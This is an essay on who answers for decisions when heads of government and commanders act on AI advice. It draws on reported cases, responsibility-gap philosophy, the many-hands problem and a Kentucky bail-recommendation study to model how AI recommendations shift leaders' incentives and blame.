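# Accountability and blame when leaders act on AI advice

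## How AI advice reaches a leader, and what it means to answer for a decision

Political and military leaders have always relied on advice from ministers, generals, intelligence analysts and sometimes friends. In the last few years, some have begun to take advice from AI systems as well. An AI adviser is an AI system that gives a decision-maker assessments or recommendations but does not act itself. It is often a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, like the ones behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Language models used this way are a recent addition to decision-support systems, the name for any software that analyses data to inform a human decision.

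The gravest decision AI advice can touch is whether and when to go to war. Most public argument about military AI concerns how wars are fought, above all autonomous weapons and software that proposes targets. In *Computer says, “war”*, the introduction to a journal issue on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue that scholars and officials have neglected this earlier step. They see two ways for AI to enter it. A machine might start hostilities itself, for instance through an automated response to a cyber attack, or it might supply predictions and recommendations to people who then decide. When people decide, a parliament or a court could always question someone afterwards, but it is much less certain whether anyone will and what they can find out.

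### An AI adviser in the National Security Council

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) gives the clearest picture of how AI advice could reach a national leader. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Chivvis and Kavanagh imagine a meeting of the US National Security Council in which an advanced AI system joins the president, the heads of defence and diplomacy, and the country's senior military officer. To explore this, they wrote a hypothetical crisis in which China blockades Taiwan and had technology and regional experts play it out. The experts had an imaginary AI assistant that could propose courses of military action and explain the likely consequences.

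The group wanted to know what kind of system the AI was and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to compare its proposals with the views of the human specialists in the room. The AI became "just another voice in the process", and nobody trusted it yet. It also took up time, because it gave the group more material to check. Chivvis and Kavanagh had expected some of their conclusions to be different, and this may well be one of them, since people usually recommend AI for its speed.

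The opposite worry also came up at the same workshop, where one expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, the former secretary of state whose reputation could silence a room. If everyone believes that the system knows more than they do, an analyst with a good objection may not raise it, and the group may accept the system's recommendation. Chivvis and Kavanagh think a well-designed assistant could instead encourage debate by criticising the favoured plan or suggesting neglected options. But they warn that a human in the loop may not be enough to stop the AI from "effectively running the show".

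These are experts' reactions to a hypothetical tool in a simulated crisis, so they show what is plausible but give little evidence of how often it would happen. The two reactions are also more compatible than they seem. A group treats an unfamiliar system as one voice among several, but after watching it be right a dozen times, it may give the system's advice the weight it would give Kissinger's. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that prior experience and training could determine whether the tool helps or harms.

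They also point out that ownership matters, because a system reflects the assumptions of whoever builds it. The agencies with the most money will probably build the best systems, and an adviser from the Department of Defense might recommend something different from one built by another body. An AI adviser is therefore not neutral, and the people who chose its model, data and instructions may not be in the meeting.

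### Three routes to the leader's desk

The simplest route is for a leader to consult a chatbot directly. Ulf Kristersson, as prime minister of Sweden, said in August 2025 that he used AI tools quite often, if only for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes examples of what he asked: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" He named ChatGPT and the French service LeChat, and said that his colleagues also used AI in their daily work, according to a Guardian report that Slashdot excerpted in *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role*. Technology experts objected. His spokesman answered that no security-sensitive information went into the tools, which addresses the risk of leaks but not the tools' influence on him. Nobody outside his office knows whether the second opinions ever changed his mind, and they were only worth having if they sometimes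 did.

Major General William "Hank" Taylor, commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters in October 2025 that he and "chat" had become "really close lately". The full exchange, in U.S. Forces Korea's *Maj. Gen. William D. "Hank" Taylor AUSA Media Roundtable Transcript* (2025), shows that he was using a chatbot to think about how people make personal decisions that affect themselves, their organisation and its readiness. He said separately that his army used AI to make predictions about supplies and intelligence and to write weekly reports. Nothing in his answer concerned an operational order, so he is a weaker example of a leader acting on AI advice than he first appears.

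The case closest to a decision to use force is more recent and less certain. Cortellessa (2026), in *What Trump Has Built*, a profile for Time magazine, reported that President Donald Trump spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, while Musk was visiting the Oval Office. Trump was then ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats. According to the passage that Goddard (2026) reproduces in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*, Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present recalled that Grok answered, in essence, that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular, and that many people would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, crowds did celebrate, and officials said he came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

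That account rests on unnamed officials. The Korea Times noted in *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The article, an AFP report, covers two senior Democrats who want the White House to preserve any such exchanges. Grok reportedly gave a fairly safe forecast of the public mood and did not recommend sending troops. The order of events still matters, because a leader who asks a machine a fairly easy question and sees the forecast come true thinks more highly of the machine, and may then ask it a harder question.

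AI advice probably reaches leaders more often through an aide, who asks the question, works the answer into a briefing or a draft, and passes it up as staff work. In November 2026 a photographer caught a member of the British prime minister's team asking ChatGPT how to make a conference speech "a little more emotive". Downing Street responded that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, writes most of his own speeches, as Lloyd (2026) reported in *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*. The wording of the speech mattered little, but a sentence in a threat assessment can reach a leader in the same way. The public learned of this case only because a photographer happened to capture it.

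*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes a dangerous case from the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began to plan action against the ship. The report was false, and the people who wrote it had used AI to produce it. Because the AI's contribution reached commanders as intelligence, they had no particular reason to ask whether a chatbot was involved. The Democrats' letter on Trump's chatbot use cites this episode, along with allegations that over-reliance on AI contributed to an American strike on an Iranian school.

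AI can also be built into the intelligence or planning system itself, where it shapes the information leaders receive before anyone thinks of a question. Erskine and Miller trace how quickly the suppliers moved. In November 2024 Anthropic joined with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and Amazon's cloud business to offer its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies. Meta opened its Llama models to the same customers that month, and Scale AI built a version that it promotes for planning military operations. OpenAI followed in December through the weapons maker Anduril. By early 2026 the US military had used Claude, through Palantir, during the operation that captured Maduro, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Fox News (2026). "Used" could mean anything from summarising documents to ranking options. If both reports are right, though, AI was involved in the same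 operation both in the Oval Office and in the military's own software, and an inquiry that examined only one would miss advice that came through the other.

In June 2025, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Its job includes "real-time analyses" of those councils' decisions, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes the membership in the present tense, and *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, from the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, lists the system among those already at work. These accounts from the government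 and the trade press establish that the system is a member, but what it has advised and whether any minister has ever gone against it remain unknown. The arrangement has one advantage over a leader using a chatbot on a private phone, which is that everybody knows the adviser is there.

### How a language model differs from older software

Decision-support software used to give its user a number, a map or a ranked list. Erskine and Miller mention that contractors working with American special forces tried out a tool for predicting Taliban attacks. Such a tool might give the probability of an attack in a given district and week. The officer who reads that figure still has to make the argument for acting on it. If she runs the same version on the same data tomorrow, she will normally get the same figure.

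A language model supplies the argument for its advice as well as the advice itself. It computes how likely each possible word fragment is to follow the text so far. The software around it picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

An AI model presents its recommendation in fluent prose, with reasons. It generates those reasons in the same way as the recommendation, and they don't necessarily describe the computation that produced it. An official asked by a minister to explain their advice may also be evasive or wrong, but the official will have to stand by the explanation later, and the model will not.

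The answer can also vary from one run to the next. Most chatbots choose each fragment of text partly at random, favoring likelier ones, and one different word near the start can change the rest of the answer. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but a leader using an ordinary chatbot has usually not done so. The leader may see only one answer when ten runs would have given that answer seven times and a different one three times, or the reverse.

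The wording of the question also affects the answer, because the model's probabilities all depend on the text it is given. "How would Venezuelans react if we captured Maduro?" is likely to produce an answer about popular feeling. "Which armed groups would resist, and for how long?" is likely to produce a much gloomier one, and both answers could be accurate. A leader who leans towards an operation can therefore get encouragement from a model without intending to rig the result, just by asking what he is curious about. Wording influences human advisers too, but a good one will sometimes tell the leader that he has asked the wrong question. A model may also do this, depending on the model and the wording.

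Erskine and Miller worry most about the fluency of language models, which they argue leads users to mistake an imitation of deliberation for the real thing. They overstate the case when they write that the models "always make things up" and are sometimes right by coincidence, since coincidence can't explain a system that answers hard questions correctly far more often than chance would allow. But their worry about responsibility applies even when the advice is good. An AI adviser cannot resign or go to prison, and a leader who thinks of it as a colleague may come to feel that it shares the responsibility, which Erskine and Miller say lets the leader "off the moral hook".

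### Four ways to answer for a decision

Accountability is a relation between a party that has made a decision and a body, such as a parliament, a court or an electorate, that can demand an explanation, question it, pass judgment and impose a sanction. It weakens when the body lacks any of these powers. For example, a committee cannot ask about a chatbot's answer if it never learns that the minister consulted one. Even if it learns everything, it cannot hold the minister to account without the power to act on what it learns.

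Moral responsibility does not require such a body. A person is morally responsible for an act when he or she deserves praise or blame for it, even if no one ever imposes a penalty. To blame someone is to hold an act against them, and people can blame the wrong person, or a machine. Liability means being answerable in law, through punishment, compensation or loss of office.

Accountability and blame are different, though confusing them in everyday speech usually does no harm. An invented crisis shows the difference. During a naval blockade, an AI adviser assesses that a foreign ship is laying mines, and the prime minister of the blockaded country orders the navy to sink it. The ship was repairing a cable, and thirty sailors die. Two naval analysts had doubted the assessment. The defence minister knew this but left their doubts out of the briefing and, when the prime minister asked whether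 anyone disagreed, told her that nobody did.

The newspapers blame the company that made the AI. Parliament holds the prime minister accountable by summoning her, questioning her for two days and voting her out. An international court later finds the attack unlawful, holds the state liable and orders it to pay compensation. The defence minister, who has not yet had to speak in public, bears the largest share of moral responsibility.

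That may have been unfair to the prime minister, but parliaments make heads of government answer for their subordinates partly so that someone always has to answer. If she had never asked whether anyone disagreed, her moral responsibility would have been considerably greater, though the headlines, the vote and the court's order could all have been the same. Or suppose her office had spent the first evening telling journalists that the computer got it wrong. That would have been blame-shifting, which means presenting a decision so that blame falls on someone or something else. It might have persuaded the newspapers, but it would not have changed what she owed to Parliament or to the dead.

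Parliament's task also depends on how the advice reached the prime minister. If she had typed the question herself, only she could explain why she worded it as she did, and the committee could check her memory only against a stored copy of the exchange. If an aide had typed it, the prime minister might truthfully say that she never knew a machine was involved. If the assessment had come from the navy's own planning system, the people best able to explain it might be engineers at a contractor the committee had never heard of.

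## Who is morally responsible when a leader follows a machine's advice

In the invented blockade, moral responsibility was fairly easy to assign because the defence minister had hidden the analysts' doubts. Suppose instead that the analysts had no doubts and the minister was honest. The navy had tested its AI adviser and the prime minister asked sensible questions, but the adviser still mistook a cable ship for a minelayer. Thirty sailors died, though nobody did anything obviously wrong. Some philosophers would call this a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine contributes to harm but no person can fairly be held responsible. Others doubt that such cases exist.

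### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the idea that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose what to do about them. With an ordinary machine, the instructions usually determine who is responsible, because they pass control from the manufacturer to the user by explaining what the machine will do. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to do that.

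A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adjusts its own program to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the program had changed since the lift was installed. If the system is a neural network, engineers cannot read off what it has learned and can only test how it behaves. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he expected the responsibility gap to widen.

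In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons of its own, and asks who is to blame. He doubts that it is the programmers, who may have warned the buyers that this could happen and who no longer control a system that learns, any more than parents control their grown-up children. The commander who sent the aircraft took a risk, as an artillery officer does. But the aircraft, unlike a shell, chooses its target, and the more it really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Sparrow thinks we cannot blame the machine either, because we can only blame what we could punish and only punish what can suffer, and he expects no machine to meet that condition in the foreseeable future. He compares robot weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but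 too young to answer for what they do.

Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. He concludes that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons at all.

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, strip the argument down to something close to this:

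1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. With some AI systems, nobody who built, owned or used the system had enough control and foresight.
3. The system itself cannot be morally responsible.
4. So there are harms for which nobody is morally responsible.

### When a person still makes the decision

The lift and the robot aircraft act without anyone's approval, but an AI adviser has no effect until somebody acts on its advice. This badly weakens the claim about control, because the prime minister could have said no, or waited an hour and sent a boat to look. Sparrow partly accepts this. He writes that requiring a human to approve any use of lethal force avoids his dilemma in the short to medium term, but that a version of it returns when people rely crucially on information from an AI. His example is a fighter pilot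 whose computer turns large amounts of radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but bases that decision on the computer's picture of the sky.

When a machine only advises, a leader's responsibility depends almost entirely on foresight. The prime minister controlled the order but lacked a true belief about the ship. That can't be enough to create a responsibility gap, or every honest intelligence failure would create one. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and the long radio delay. Nobody is to blame, and society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost. We might say the same if a careful officer with binoculars had misidentified the cable ship. AI advice is a special case only if something about it keeps leaders from finding out what they need to know. The most likely obstacles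 are opacity, time pressure and the lack of any way to check the advice.

Opacity is probably a leader's weakest excuse. Nobody can look inside a neural network to see why it took the ship for a minelayer, but a human adviser such as an admiral is opaque too. Matthias makes this comparison in a footnote, noting that people invented examinations and psychological tests because they cannot see into each other's heads. The prime minister also knows that she cannot see the system's reasons. A driver who hits someone in fog is not excused by poor visibility, because he could have slowed down. Similarly, she has to justify staking lives on an assessment that nobody could explain.

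Time pressure is a better excuse, because a leader with a few minutes and a single recommendation may have no real choice. Sparrow expected air combat to become too fast for human decisions. Most decisions to go to war take days or weeks, but a missile warning can leave only minutes. Even then, someone decided in advance that the warning would come with a recommendation and no second source to compare it with. Much of the responsibility belongs to that person, who may be the same leader.

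The hardest case is advice that no one can check. Matthias discusses a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for rural areas without a senior pathologist. An expert could confirm each diagnosis, but a clinic with an expert would not need the machine. Leaders face the same problem, because advice is most useful to them when their own staff could not have produced it, and those staff are then badly placed to check it.

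A doctor can at least ask how often an AI system has been right. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) explains why this is much harder with war. The failure of a secret code can be discovered because the enemy acts on the messages it reads, but nobody can rerun history to learn whether a pre-emptive strike was necessary. States also rarely decide to go to war, and typically face a new enemy each time, so there is little data for training or testing a system.

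Uncheckable advice does not necessarily leave a gap in responsibility. A leader who acts on it when the system has no record on that kind of question is gambling, and ought to know it. She is more blameworthy if she could have waited. If waiting was also a gamble, because a real minelayer would have sunk other ships within the hour, she had to take one risk or the other and may not deserve blame for a bad outcome. Leaders with human advisers have always faced such choices too. Some of the advice can also be checked even when the whole cannot. A navy can test how often a system recognises a cable ship, and anyone can score a forecast of next week's Taliban attacks once the week is over.

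### Misplaced responsibility

Toni Erskine, Miller's co-author, agrees that no one can sensibly blame the machine. In her view, a moral agent must be able to understand moral demands, reflect on its reasons and act accordingly, but it does not need to be able to suffer. She counts most states as moral agents, even though states feel nothing. If she is right, Sparrow's conclusion about machines is true but his argument for it is flawed.

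To be morally responsible, a machine would have to be able to question and revise the aims its makers gave it, and Erskine holds that no existing system can do this. This test is hard to apply to language models. A model asked to reconsider its advice on moral grounds will often change the advice and give a reason. But changing an answer is much less than changing one's aims, and there is no settled way to tell whether a model has aims of its own to change.

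If the machine is not a moral agent, it cannot share the responsibility. Two ministers who decide on a war together may each feel only half responsible, perhaps wrongly, but the other minister can at least bear the rest. When a leader feels that she has shared a decision with software, nobody bears the part of the responsibility she gives up. Erskine calls this "misplaced responsibility", the false belief that relying on AI relieves leaders of their duties of restraint, which include going to war only for a just cause, as a last resort, and in proportion to what is at stake. The abstract of the BISA conference talk *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024) describes the same danger as a perception that people have been displaced as the relevant decision-makers.

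On this view, belief in a responsibility gap contributes to the problem because it gives leaders an excuse. This is a little unfair to Sparrow, who wanted to stop armies from using autonomous weapons, not to excuse anyone.

People do see more in machines than is there. Erskine recounts the test of a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them. It lost one leg after another, as its engineer intended, and dragged itself on until the colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane. A system that argues in fluent prose could presumably inspire at least as much feeling as the robot did. But the colonel felt pity, whereas Erskine's argument depends on leaders feeling deference. Her claim has the advantage that experiments can test it, because it concerns what people believe, while no experiment could settle whether anyone deserves blame for the cable ship.

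Erskine also worries about how a forecast affects a leader's judgment. Suppose a state may strike first only if an attack is imminent. The leader has to judge this without knowing the future, and her doubt gives her reason to hold back. If a system puts the probability of an attack at 87 per cent, she may feel that it has already made the judgment for her.

In later work, Erskine and a co-author extend the worry from leaders to the state as a whole. They argue that states can learn from being blamed, and cite Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2016 the inquiry concluded that the war had not been a last resort and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. The government then reviewed how information and advice moved through its national security system.

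Erskine and the co-author think that AI could gradually weaken this ability. New systems may bypass the people who used to review advice, and nobody may be able to reconstruct the steps a model contributed. An institution that trusts its software may allow less time for checking. They also expect systems trained on past data to keep a state acting as it has before. Such a state could still hear condemnation from abroad but would struggle to work out what to change.

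All this is a prediction, and no case supports it yet. The point about the past fits statistical forecasting tools better than language models, which can describe an option without precedent if asked. The point about checking is more convincing because it requires only an overworked ministry. If officials drop a review because the software is usually right, they will not know after a disaster what the review would have caught.

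### Many hands

In most governments, many people stand between the machine and the leader. So many officials contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to say who is morally responsible for it. This difficulty is usually called the problem of many hands, a name the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

The assessment of the cable ship might have reached the prime minister as follows. A developer trained the system on very few pictures of cable ships and wrote in the manual that it sometimes mistook them for minelayers. The integrator who fitted the system to the navy's screens left this warning off because officers had asked for a simpler display. A junior analyst saw "minelayer, 80 per cent" and passed it on. An adviser limited to one page dropped the percentage and wrote that the ship was laying mines. The prime minister read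 the page and gave the order.

Thompson argues that two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to ask what each person caused, and whether that person acted freely and knowingly. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) adds that describing the harm narrowly helps. The integrator is responsible for the missing warning rather than for thirty deaths, and the adviser is responsible for presenting a probability as a fact. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because although the prime minister could not have foreseen this particular omission, warnings get lost on the way up in every large organisation, and a competent leader takes precautions against that.

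Thompson concedes that everyone's shares of the blame can add up to less than the disaster warrants. This shortfall may be the closest that AI advice comes to producing a responsibility gap, and it is much older than AI. AI involves more people, many of them in private companies, and gives each of them a machine to blame. Matthias seems to have shifted his focus towards the companies. Nearly twenty years after naming the gap, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling firms like Google and Apple.

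Integrators are the people in this chain most likely to be overlooked, and they go unnoticed when they do their job well. Müller and colleagues use the term for people who make an AI system fit the organisation that will use it, such as project managers, lawyers and interface experts. They point out that the summary of NATO's AI strategy discusses developing and using AI throughout, but mentions integration only when it covers making systems work together.

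Integrators have to understand both sides, because developers often know little about war and ministers often know little about software. But a minister can overrule an integrator, or dismiss one who is an outside consultant, so an integrator who thinks a display is misleading may keep quiet. Users also push for simplicity. Müller and colleagues cite American military planning software from 2003, whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter their plans and avoided the richer method it offered. An integrator who objected to the simpler display but was overruled bears little of the blame for the cable ship, and whoever overruled him bears more.

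Sometimes there is no integrator. Müller and colleagues describe how senior American officials discussed a coming attack in Yemen on Signal, an ordinary messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had stored a wrong number. The encryption worked, but nobody had the job of asking whether a phone that updates its own contacts was suitable for planning an attack. A leader who consults a chatbot on a private phone is in the same situation. She has chosen the tool, accepted its settings and worded the question, so she bears responsibility that a longer chain would have spread among several people.

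### Who ends up with the blame

The people who deserve blame are not always the ones who get it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation at the person's expense.

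Madeleine Clare Elish's fullest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The pipe that set off the accident had been clogging for weeks, and the managers had kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the story left out the people who had designed the control room and skimped on maintenance.

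After the sinking of the cable ship, would the crumple zone be the prime minister or the junior analyst? The prime minister doesn't fit Elish's description, even though she is closest to the decision and everyone knows her name, because she had more control than anyone else in the chain. She might fit it in a case like the missile warning, where she would have only minutes to decide. Blaming her for everything after the sinking might be excessive, but the blame would at least fall on someone who could have stopped the attack.

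The analyst fits much better. He sat nearest to the machine, could not change how it worked, and passed the assessment on under his own name. He would also have trouble telling his side of the story, because an analyst in naval intelligence can rarely talk to reporters, while a prime minister has a press office. Early news coverage of Three Mile Island, for example, relied on press releases from the plant's managers, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator. The public might also blame the machine itself, as people were quite willing to do in an experiment by Kneer and Christen based on Sparrow's robot aircraft.

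Even when the leader is blamed, that blame can keep the system from being fixed. If voters remove the prime minister and the matter ends there, her successor inherits the same software, with the same warning missing from the screen.

### A gap that institutions choose

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a US defence institute, Lukas Filler (2026) argues against the idea of a responsibility gap. If nobody can answer for a decision made with AI, he says, an institution either chose to let that happen or was negligent. He compares the commander to a navy captain who is asleep when her ship is in a negligent collision. The navy removes her anyway, because it was her job to build a crew that acts responsibly without her. Filler likens trusting an algorithm without questioning it to opening fire on an unverified report. He argues that commanders who cannot explain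 when a system is reliable have not earned the right to delegate lethal action to it.

Filler thinks that AI can make responsibility easier to trace, since a system can record the information it used and the options it rejected. But a record is not enough to hold anyone to account. He fears a "moral car wash", in which layers of scores and approvals let leaders feel that violence was technically authorised and not their own act. Senior people plead that they did not know enough, and the operators below them get the blame.

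Others have reached similar conclusions about weapons. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the problem can be solved within the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that people could accept responsibility in advance for what a machine will do, in exchange for a prestigious office. Heads of government arguably do something like this already. But such a promise gives the public someone to punish without making that person deserve it. Thompson observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that doing so often cuts short the search for others at fault.

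Filler's captain raises the same difficulty. If she trained her crew well, the navy may still have good reasons to remove her, but it has not shown that she did anything wrong. Saying that an institution chose the gap also doesn't identify a responsible person, which brings back the problem of many hands. Filler would assign responsibilities beforehand, with developers answering for foreseeable design flaws, operators for using the system sensibly, commanders for authorising it, and states for the rules. Thompson likewise wants governments to name overseers who must find and fix an organisation's weaknesses, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they don't. A government that does this leaves little of the gap, and people who could have done it but didn't are responsible at least for that failure. Filler seems to have the stronger argument about advice, as opposed to weapons that choose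 their own targets.

Filler also argues that commanders who knowingly keep a slower or less discriminating human process, when a more precise and tightly constrained AI tool is available, accept avoidable deaths to feel innocent. He counts this as a case of dirty hands, the philosophers' term for the guilt that stays with leaders even when they had good reason to do harm.

In a reversed version of the blockade case, the AI adviser correctly identifies a cable ship, but the admirals insist that it is laying mines, and the prime minister sides with them because she distrusts machines. This is an override, a decision against the AI adviser's recommendation, and it kills the same thirty sailors. She would find it hard to explain to their families why she ignored the system. Filler's argument depends on evidence that the system is better than the people it would overrule. A navy can collect that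 evidence for identifying ships, but hardly anyone can collect it for deciding whether to start a war. So a leader may have a duty to take the machine's advice very seriously on what the ship is, but a much weaker duty on whether to sink it.

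## How a recommendation changes a leader's incentives and sense of responsibility

Suppose the prime minister in the blockade is still undecided when her AI adviser recommends sinking the ship. If the system is any good, she now has more reason to think the ship is laying mines. She can also expect less blame if she sinks it and turns out to be wrong, because she can say she followed the best advice available. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates these two ways a recommendation can change a decision, by informing it and by reducing the personal consequences of a mistake for whoever followed the recommendation.

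A recommendation adds a judgement to a prediction. "80 per cent likely to be a minelayer" is a prediction. To turn it into "sink it", somebody has to decide what probability is high enough to justify an attack, and a more cautious designer could turn the same 80 per cent into "wait". Governments often introduce predictions and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which of them changed people's decisions. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found an exception in Kentucky's criminal courts.

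### Bail judges in Kentucky

Within 24 hours of an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer telephoned a judge and described the case. The judge took a few minutes to decide whether to require money bail. The officer could also tell the judge the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high), which was meant to predict whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The level came from a checklist that gave up to 24 points for things like missed court dates and pending cases.

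In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The checklist stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

Albright's model assumes that judges care only about their reputations. If a judge grants lenient bail and the defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If she keeps someone in jail who would have caused no trouble, nobody can prove it, although jailing people still has some cost for her. She compares the two expected costs and demands money when

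(chance of misconduct under lenient bail) × (its cost to the judge) > (chance that demanding money keeps the defendant in jail) × (its cost to the judge)

If recommendations only give judges information, the new law should have changed nothing, because judges already had the risk levels. If a recommendation to release a defendant also reduces the blame a judge faces for that defendant's later misconduct, lenient bail should become more common, but only for defendants with low or moderate risk.

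Records of about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 fit the second prediction. The rate of lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 per cent. There was no similar change for high-risk defendants.

This raw figure probably overstates the effect. Before the law, officers could leave the risk level out of the call, and afterwards they had to include it, so part of the change may come from judges learning the risk level. Albright therefore looks at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is barely different from someone with 14, but the law recommended lenient bail only for the person with 13. After the law, the gap in lenient bail rates between the two groups grew by 6.2 percentage points, on a base of 16 per cent.

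Some of that growth could come from judges who were hearing the risk level for the first time. To estimate how much, Albright compares cases on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the law's recommendation was the same and only the label differed. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points from the recommendation itself, or a 30 to 40 per cent increase in lenient decisions in marginal cases.

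The 80 per cent figure is a rough estimate because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. But a simpler check supports a similar conclusion. Judges could already tell without a checklist that defendants with clean records and minor charges were low risk, yet the rate of lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

The judges changed their decisions without learning much, but it is less certain that they did so to avoid blame. Court records don't show what judges feared, so Albright infers the role of liability from the pattern of their decisions. Some judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because agreeing was easier than giving even a short reason for disagreeing. Albright supports the liability explanation with anecdotes. During an attempt at bail reform in New York City, judges routinely said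 in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

Unlike a head of government, bail judges make the same kind of decision repeatedly. Their recommendation also came from an elected legislature, which gave them a much better excuse than advice from a chatbot would. But like a head of government, they must quickly guess what somebody else will do, and they may lose office over a mistake that everyone can see.

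The Kentucky law also shows how much depends on who sets the cut-off. The law recommended lenient bail for defendants with low or moderate risk, who made up about 90 per cent of the total, although judges had been granting it in only 32 per cent of cases. A cut-off that matched existing practice would have been 4 points instead of 14. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail and chose a cut-off that protected judges from blame for releasing them. Whoever sets up an AI adviser to recommend force only above a certain probability makes a similar choice. With a language model there may be no explicit cut-off, and the wording of the question could shift the advice without anyone deciding that it should.

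### The same rule in a crisis

A similar rule can describe a leader who has to decide whether to strike first. Let p be the probability that the enemy is about to attack. The leader suffers political damage Cs if she strikes when no attack was coming, and Cw if she waits when one was. This damage, such as lost votes or a ruined reputation, may have little to do with how many people die. The numbers in this illustration are invented, and nobody has measured such damage for a real leader.

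If she strikes, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × Cs. If she waits, it is p × Cw. She strikes when waiting would cost her more:

p × Cw > (1 − p) × Cs

Rearranged, this becomes

p > Cs / (Cs + Cw)

Suppose a leader's expected blame is 60 for striking wrongly (Cs) and 40 for waiting wrongly (Cw). She strikes only when she thinks an attack is more than 60 per cent likely. If her AI adviser recommends a strike and she expects this to halve the blame for striking wrongly, Cs falls to 30 and the threshold falls to 30/70, or about 43 per cent. She may also expect more blame for waiting wrongly if she has ignored the advice. If that raises Cw to 60, the threshold falls to about 33 per cent. Advice to wait raises the threshold.

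| Advice | Cs | Cw | Threshold for striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or advice that gives no cover | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Strike: following it gives cover | 30 | 40 | 0.43 |
| Strike: defying it also costs more | 30 | 60 | 0.33 |
| Wait: following it gives cover | 60 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Wait: defying it also costs more | 90 | 20 | 0.82 |

A leader who thinks an enemy attack is as likely as not will wait if she has no advice and strike if an AI system recommends striking, even though her estimate of the chance of attack is the same in both cases. She doesn't have to be cynical to do this, because the recommendation may make a strike feel easier to defend, and she may mistake that feeling for confidence that an attack is coming.

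In a real crisis the advice would also change p, and it would be hard to separate the two effects. Suppose she first thinks an attack is 35 per cent likely, and the system's analysis persuades her that it is 50 per cent likely. That is below her original threshold of 0.60, so the information alone would not have led her to strike. But it is above her threshold with cover, 0.43, so she strikes. Afterwards she could truthfully say that the advice had changed her mind about the danger. In Kentucky, Albright could separate the effects because the risk levels came before the recommendations. A cabinet could try something similar by getting the system's estimate, writing down a provisional decision, and only then asking for its recommendation.

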